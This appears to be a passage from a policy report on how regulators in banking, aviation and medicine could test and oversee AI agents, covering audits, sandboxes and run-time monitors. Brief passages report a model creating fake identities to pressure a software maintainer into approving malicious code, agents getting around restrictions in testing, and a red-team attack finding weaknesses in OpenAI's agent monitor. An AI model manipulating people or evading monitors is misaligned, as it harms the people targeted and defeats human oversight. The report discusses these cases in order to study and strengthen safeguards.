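Kelly and colleagues had this problem with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they used to help select their questions. By the time they ran the final tests, Google had retired the model and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave it out. Even Google's own researchers could not test the version they had started with, so a bank examiner may also be unable to repeat last year's test. An examiner could ask the bank to keep access to the version it validated, but the AI company would have to agree.

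An AI agent can change in important ways without a new model. Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning costs more. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 67.6% of the time at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. A bank that lowered the setting to save money could make its agent much less reliable. A rule that requires banks to report new model versions would not cover this change, a rewritten instruction or a new tool.

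The old US guidance on model risk assumed that each model had an owner, a validator and limits on acceptable performance. An opinion article in American Banker argues that this assumption fails when several agents share a process, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input and mistakes are passed on. If the bakery pays the wrong account, the fault might lie with the agent that read the invoice, the mill's agent that confirmed the number or the agent meant to detect fraud. An examiner needs the record of every exchange to find out which agent was at fault, and part of that record belongs to the mill.

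### What regulators have proposed

EASA has gone furthest in describing how people might oversee systems that act alone. Its June 2026 concept paper extends to Level 3, which it calls "advanced automation". EASA says these systems could lead to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

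The concept paper divides Level 3 in two, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. At Level 3A, a person watches from a distance and can step in when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, no person takes part. EASA proposes two forms of oversight to match:

- Remote oversight relies on a person who intervenes only after an alert. As with a ship's master on land, this person can help only if the system notices the problem early enough.
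- Delegated oversight gives the watching to a separate system, designed to do what an attentive person would do.

The second idea is promising, but the authority would have to assess the overseer too, and an overseer built on the same language model as the agent might make the same mistakes. Vaid's AI reviewer is mildly encouraging, since it approved only one of 172 cheats. But with a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3%, far too high for a system that was the only protection against a crash.

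Level 3 is also not the same thing as an AI agent, because EASA's levels measure how much authority a system has more than how varied its inputs are. A system that lands an aircraft when the pilot has collapsed would act alone, but its only task would be to land on a runway. The payments agent might be harder to test even if a person had to approve every transfer, because what it reads is so varied.

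The proposals are far from becoming rules. The public could comment on the concept paper until 12 August. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's first formal proposal for AI rules covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In September, the agency had yet to publish its responses to comments on that proposal. Pilots have also objected to the direction of the proposals. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and cautions against rules that could seem to give AI operational authority.

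In its September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer the question. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person's role has to be realistic when something goes wrong.

Among bank supervisors, the OCC has the most specific material on agents. In its November framework, it tells examiners to consider the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight. Uses with serious consequences may call for less autonomy and more independent validation. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This lets them use their existing powers and habits, since a wrong payment is an operational failure whether a clerk or an agent makes it. But faults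 peculiar to agents, such as copying one another's violations, may have no obvious place in an ordinary operational review.

The framework doesn't establish how to validate an agent. An OCC report quoted in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* says advanced AI brings "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving". The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

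In medicine, the FDA's August discussion paper suggests testing each competence separately. Such tests would be a useful start for an agent, but they could miss mistakes between steps. An agent might read invoices and follow payment rules well, but apply the right rule to yesterday's invoice instead of today's.

### Agents that regulators could assess now

Regulators arguably need not solve all these problems first. A bank could give the bakery's agent a narrow task and enforce the limits with ordinary software. The software might let the agent pay only suppliers the owner has already approved, only to account numbers the owner has confirmed, and no more than €2,000 a day in total. An examiner can inspect those limits with existing methods, because programmers wrote them line by line. Within those limits, the bakery can lose at most €2,000 a day until someone notices.

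Participants in the UK's first nuclear sandbox took the same approach when they relied on a strong container to make the glovebox robot safe. Harker is right to be confident in bank examiners' existing tools for agents of this kind.

Limits on an agent's payments have to cover totals as well as single payments. A limit of €500 per payment would not protect a bakery from 100 payments in one afternoon. Even with a daily limit of €2,000 per customer, a bank could face €20 million in mistaken payments in a day if 10,000 businesses used the same agent and a new version of the model made the same mistake for all of them. The bank therefore also needs a limit across all accounts and a way to stop every agent at once. Because agents have sometimes got around restrictions during testing, the limits should be in software that the agent cannot alter.

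UpDoc, an insulin app, is the first AI agent the FDA has cleared, according to Innolitics. It probably follows a similar pattern, because fixed rules calculate the dose, and the FDA could review those rules like any other software.

The other part of the argument is that the firm remains responsible. According to the American Banker article, courts are holding the organisations that deploy AI liable, and regulators hold the bank accountable whoever built the model. AI companies' contracts typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A bank that may have to pay for its agent's mistakes without insurance has a strong reason to limit what the agent can do.

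Liability is less useful when nobody notices the loss. A bakery that overpays by €30 on a few invoices a month may never complain, and the bank has little reason to look for the error. Compensation also works much better for financial losses than for harm to health, because a hospital cannot give back two months of missed treatment.

Regulators could therefore now assess only those agents whose worst permitted action would be tolerable, and whose mistakes someone would notice and could reverse. These include the restricted payments agent, an agent that drafts transfers for a person to approve one at a time, and probably an agent that can freeze a suspicious payment for an hour but not release one. They don't include an agent with open access to email, the web and a company's main account, however well it performs in a demonstration.

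Whether a regulator needs to know the error rate of an agent that reorders hospital treatment depends on how the hospital uses it. If the agent can move only routine check-ups, by no more than a week in total, and staff can see and undo every change, the regulator can judge the worst outcome without knowing how often the agent is wrong. If the hospital relies on the agent to bring urgent patients forward, limits on its actions don't help, because the harm comes from failing to move a patient up the list. The regulator would then need to know how many urgent patients the agent misses, and would have to measure this with the hospital's other agents running.

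## Ways to supply the missing capacity

To measure how many urgent patients a hospital's agent misses, a regulator needs people who can design the test, a working copy of the agent, and a realistic imitation of the hospital to run it in. No regulator in the five sectors has publicly shown that it has all three. Governments and companies are trying four ways to supply what regulators lack: public testing institutes, outside auditors, supervised trials, and simple software that overrides a learned system when it does something dangerous.

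### Public testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test AI models. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, probably far more machine-learning specialists than most sector regulators employ.

Sharing testers makes sense because submissions arrive unevenly. Suppose five regulators each receive an average of one model a month that needs independent testing, and each has enough staff to test two a month. If submissions arrive at random, at least one regulator will have more than it can handle in about a third of months. If the same staff worked in one institute that could test ten models a month, it would have more than it could handle in about one month in 70.

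That calculation assumes that any tester can test any product, but someone skilled at getting a language model to write malware may not recognise a cracked weld on an ultrasonic scan. Both institutes have mostly tested general-purpose language models for dangers such as cyber attacks and help with making weapons. This experience is useful for assessing AI agents but much less useful for assessing eye tests. It is unclear whether either institute has tested a product for a regulator in any of the five sectors. The NRC's work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is a better model for specialised products, because the laboratory already had the welds.

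Testing agents also carries risks. A summary linked from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small news site, describes a UK institute's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model created fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A regulator testing a payments agent will need an environment from which the agent cannot reach real people or accounts.

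The institutes' main weakness is that they have little legal power to obtain models. The UK institute has obtained them by agreement with the companies. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the US government. According to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the government has also not published its rulebook for the most capable models. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether its standards would suit a bank or a hospital.

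Many sector regulators can refuse an application but have few people to run the model. The FDA or the FAA could therefore require applicants to send their frozen models to an institute for testing as a condition of approval. This would work less well for a bank's AI agent, which usually needs no approval and runs on another company's language model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside auditor can work inside the company, where the model and the data already are. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It was investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research.

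*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools. Their work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. No public account of a sector regulator's review of a machine-learning system describes access this close.

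METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, and that index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

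Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers, which is plausible, but Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

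METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust. METR could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

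The arrangement still depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could not make the company continue. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have continued the check.

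Regulators already handle confidential files, so a rule could also let the company redact trade secrets from the public version of an audit while giving the regulator the full text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a similar proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. The regulator would still need someone who could understand the full version.

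### Who pays the auditor

Donations pay for most of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. One of its donors is the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so one regulator is already buying some of the expertise it lacks.

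Donors are unlikely to pay for audits of every learned system, however. METR spent about 27 person-weeks at Anthropic on one broad question. Spending as long on each of the 295 AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 would have taken more than 150 people working all year. Most devices are much simpler than an AI company, but even a tenth of that effort would be expensive. The audited companies would probably have to pay for it, as shipowners pay classification societies.

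The White House is relying on auditors that the companies choose. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
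- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models do not enter digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways".

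*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. None of the commitments it lists is to publish the auditors' findings or give them to a regulator. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and outsiders might never learn the result.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise in assessing the most capable models and be independent, meaning that they own no shares in the company and do not depend on it. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture, which has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, is too large to depend on the company but has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

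An audit of an AI company's model could also save a bank examiner some work, if the examiner is allowed to read the audit and the bank is still using the version the auditor tested.

### Supervised trials in the UK

In a supervised trial, or sandbox, a regulator watches a company try out a product under agreed conditions. Participants in the first UK nuclear sandbox discussed hypothetical systems, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now works with real systems.

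The FCA's AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use AI with customers. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, describes it as a way past "POC paralysis", in which a firm builds a proof of concept (POC) but never uses it. The FCA supplies advice and oversight, and a private company, Advai, supplies technical help. The first firms joined in October 2025. They included Gain Credit and the home insurer Homeprotect, according to the regulation-tracking site *Live Updates*.

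The second group began testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome (Retail Banker International, 2026). Their projects include investment guidance, checks for money laundering and "agentic payments", which may resemble the bakery's bill-paying agent. The tests involve real customers and are due to end this month. The FCA has promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (*FS25/5*), so outsiders cannot yet tell how often the systems were wrong or whether the FCA stopped any of them.

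Live trials can supply evidence that a laboratory cannot, because real customers send invoices that no tester would think of. They are less useful for rare dangers. If 200 small businesses each let an agent pay 30 bills a week from April to December, it would make about 234,000 payments. If one invoice in 10,000 were fraudulent, the agent would receive about 23 fraudulent invoices. Even if it refused them all, it could still be deceived by up to 12% of such invoices in the long run. Fraudsters may also take little interest in an agent until thousands of businesses use it.

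The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a similar programme, the AI Airlock. Its second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, covered seven technologies, including software that writes a doctor's notes (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026) and tools that help to diagnose cancer and rare diseases. Companies could test their products on old patient records with the names removed or on invented data. They could also run a product in a clinic without letting it affect anyone's care (NHS, *Building on the spirit of exploration*).

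The Airlock found that products built on language models can drift beyond their intended purpose if nothing restrains them. For example, a note-taking program might start to suggest diagnoses, and its maker would then need evidence that they were right. The Airlock also recommended that the pass marks in change control plans have some clinical meaning. For an eye test, a plan might limit how many patients who need treatment soon are missed, since that number could rise even as overall accuracy improved.

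The companies carried out all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The MHRA helped choose the questions and advised on methods. The lessons are useful, but they still rest on applicant evidence. The MHRA has £3.6 million for the programme over three years, which would pay for 12 specialists at £100,000 a year each and leave nothing for a laboratory.

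Both programmes give regulators' staff practice with real products, which the courses in the NRC's training plan cannot fully replace. They also create the same conflict of interest as ClassNK's long involvement in the Japanese ship project, unless a separate team assesses any real submission, as happens at the UK's nuclear regulator.

### Simple monitors that override the model

The last remedy, run-time assurance, reduces how much the regulator has to know about the model. A simple program monitors a complicated one and takes over before the complicated one can break a safety limit. The US Air Force has used the idea on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the complicated program. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system pulls it up, and it has saved pilots who had lost consciousness.

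Suppose a company wants a neural network to fly a delivery drone using camera images. The drone must not go below 30 metres on its way to a customer, so programmers write a separate monitor that reads its height and speed of descent many times a second. If the drone will soon be unable to stop its descent in time, the monitor disconnects the network and makes the drone climb.

The monitor has to take over at this height:

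h = 30 + vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here *v* is the speed of descent, and *t* is the longest delay before the motors respond, say 1 second. *a* is a lower bound on how quickly the drone can slow its fall, say 3 metres per second every second, and *e* is the largest error in the height reading, say 5 metres.

| Speed of descent | Height lost before the drone stops descending | Height at which the monitor takes over |
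|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 12 m | 47 m |
| 12 m/s | 36 m | 71 m |
| 18 m/s | 72 m | 107 m |

A reviewer can check all of this by conventional means, without knowing how often the network makes mistakes. The code is short enough to trace to its requirements, and engineers can measure the delay and the braking with a full load and a weak battery. The formula assumes the drone does not speed up during the one-second delay, so the reviewer should ask for the highest speed the network could bring the drone to in that time.

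However, the monitor uses only the drone's height and speed, so it would not stop the network from flying the drone into a crane 80 metres up. Climbing could cause an accident if a helicopter were overhead. If the height sensor were off by more than 5 metres, the monitor might act too late.

The drone also has to go below 30 metres to deliver anything, so the company needs a different rule for the last part of the flight. The monitor might then allow a slow descent over the customer's garden. If the network mistakes a child on the lawn for a shadow, the drone will come down on the child, and the monitor won't stop it because its speed and location are both allowed.

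Suppose the network starts a dangerous dive in one flight in 1,000, and the monitor fails once in every 100,000 dives. The drone will crash this way about once in 100 million flights. If the network also overlooks a person under the drone in one flight in 100,000, that will happen 1,000 times as often as the crashes, and a better height monitor won't prevent it. The company could add a sensor that detects people without machine learning, but if that sensor worked well enough, the company would have little need for the network to detect people.

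The same problem rules out a simple monitor for PilotEye or the eye test, because their most serious error is to miss something and no simple program can detect such a miss.

EASA applies a related principle to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should meet requirements that match the risk if people rely on that output unchecked. A regulator could treat a learned component the same way for each hazard. For the drone, the regulator could ask little about how the network controls height and much more about how well it detects people.

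Monitors for AI agents are harder to trust, because an agent might find a way around them. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this. A hard limit on payments is safer than such monitoring, because it doesn't depend on working out what the agent is trying to do.

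### Sector regulators or a central AI regulator

People who agree that regulators need more expertise disagree about where to put it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In the UK, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes proposed an AI Authority in a private member's bill. It would have looked for gaps between existing regulators, coordinated their work and accredited AI auditors. Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wants the US government to be able to block the release of systems that threaten national security, according to CGTN.

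The best argument for a central regulator is that many products now rely on the same few models. If a bank, a hospital and an airline all use the same language model, three regulators could each spend months examining it, or each assume another had done so. A central body could examine the model once and deal directly with the supplier, which a sector regulator may have no power to inspect. The central body could also offer specialists a career among colleagues who do the same work.

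Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued at the same 2023 hearing for regulating particular uses of AI and building on existing agencies. The UK government's 2023 white paper similarly warned that a new regulator would add confusion and conflict with existing ones. The current White House also wants no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), AGORA's summary of the proposal.

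Their best argument is that an error rate means little unless you know what the system is used for. The FDA could accept that IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, but the same miss rate could be unacceptable in a detector that a pilotless aircraft relies on. People who know medicine or aviation have to make those judgements, and they already have most of the legal powers.

Montgomery's argument is stronger for deciding whether to allow a product, but it does not solve the shortage of testers or give regulators access to suppliers. In 2023 Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, proposed a partial solution that would leave decisions with existing agencies but give them new powers to demand information about important algorithms. The EU also combines the two approaches. Its AI Act sets general requirements for all sectors, and EASA is writing them into aviation rules, which should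 keep one authority responsible for the aircraft.

A central institute could test the rented language model behind the bakery's agent and examine the AI company that supplies it, if the law gave the institute access. The bank's supervisor would still have to examine the instructions, payment limits and fraud checks that the bank had added. It would also need a few specialists of its own to notice if the institute had tested a different version of the model or left the kind of invoice that fools the agent out of its tests. Without them, the supervisor would depend on the institute as the FAA once depended on Boeing's staff, although the institute, unlike Boeing, would have no product to sell.
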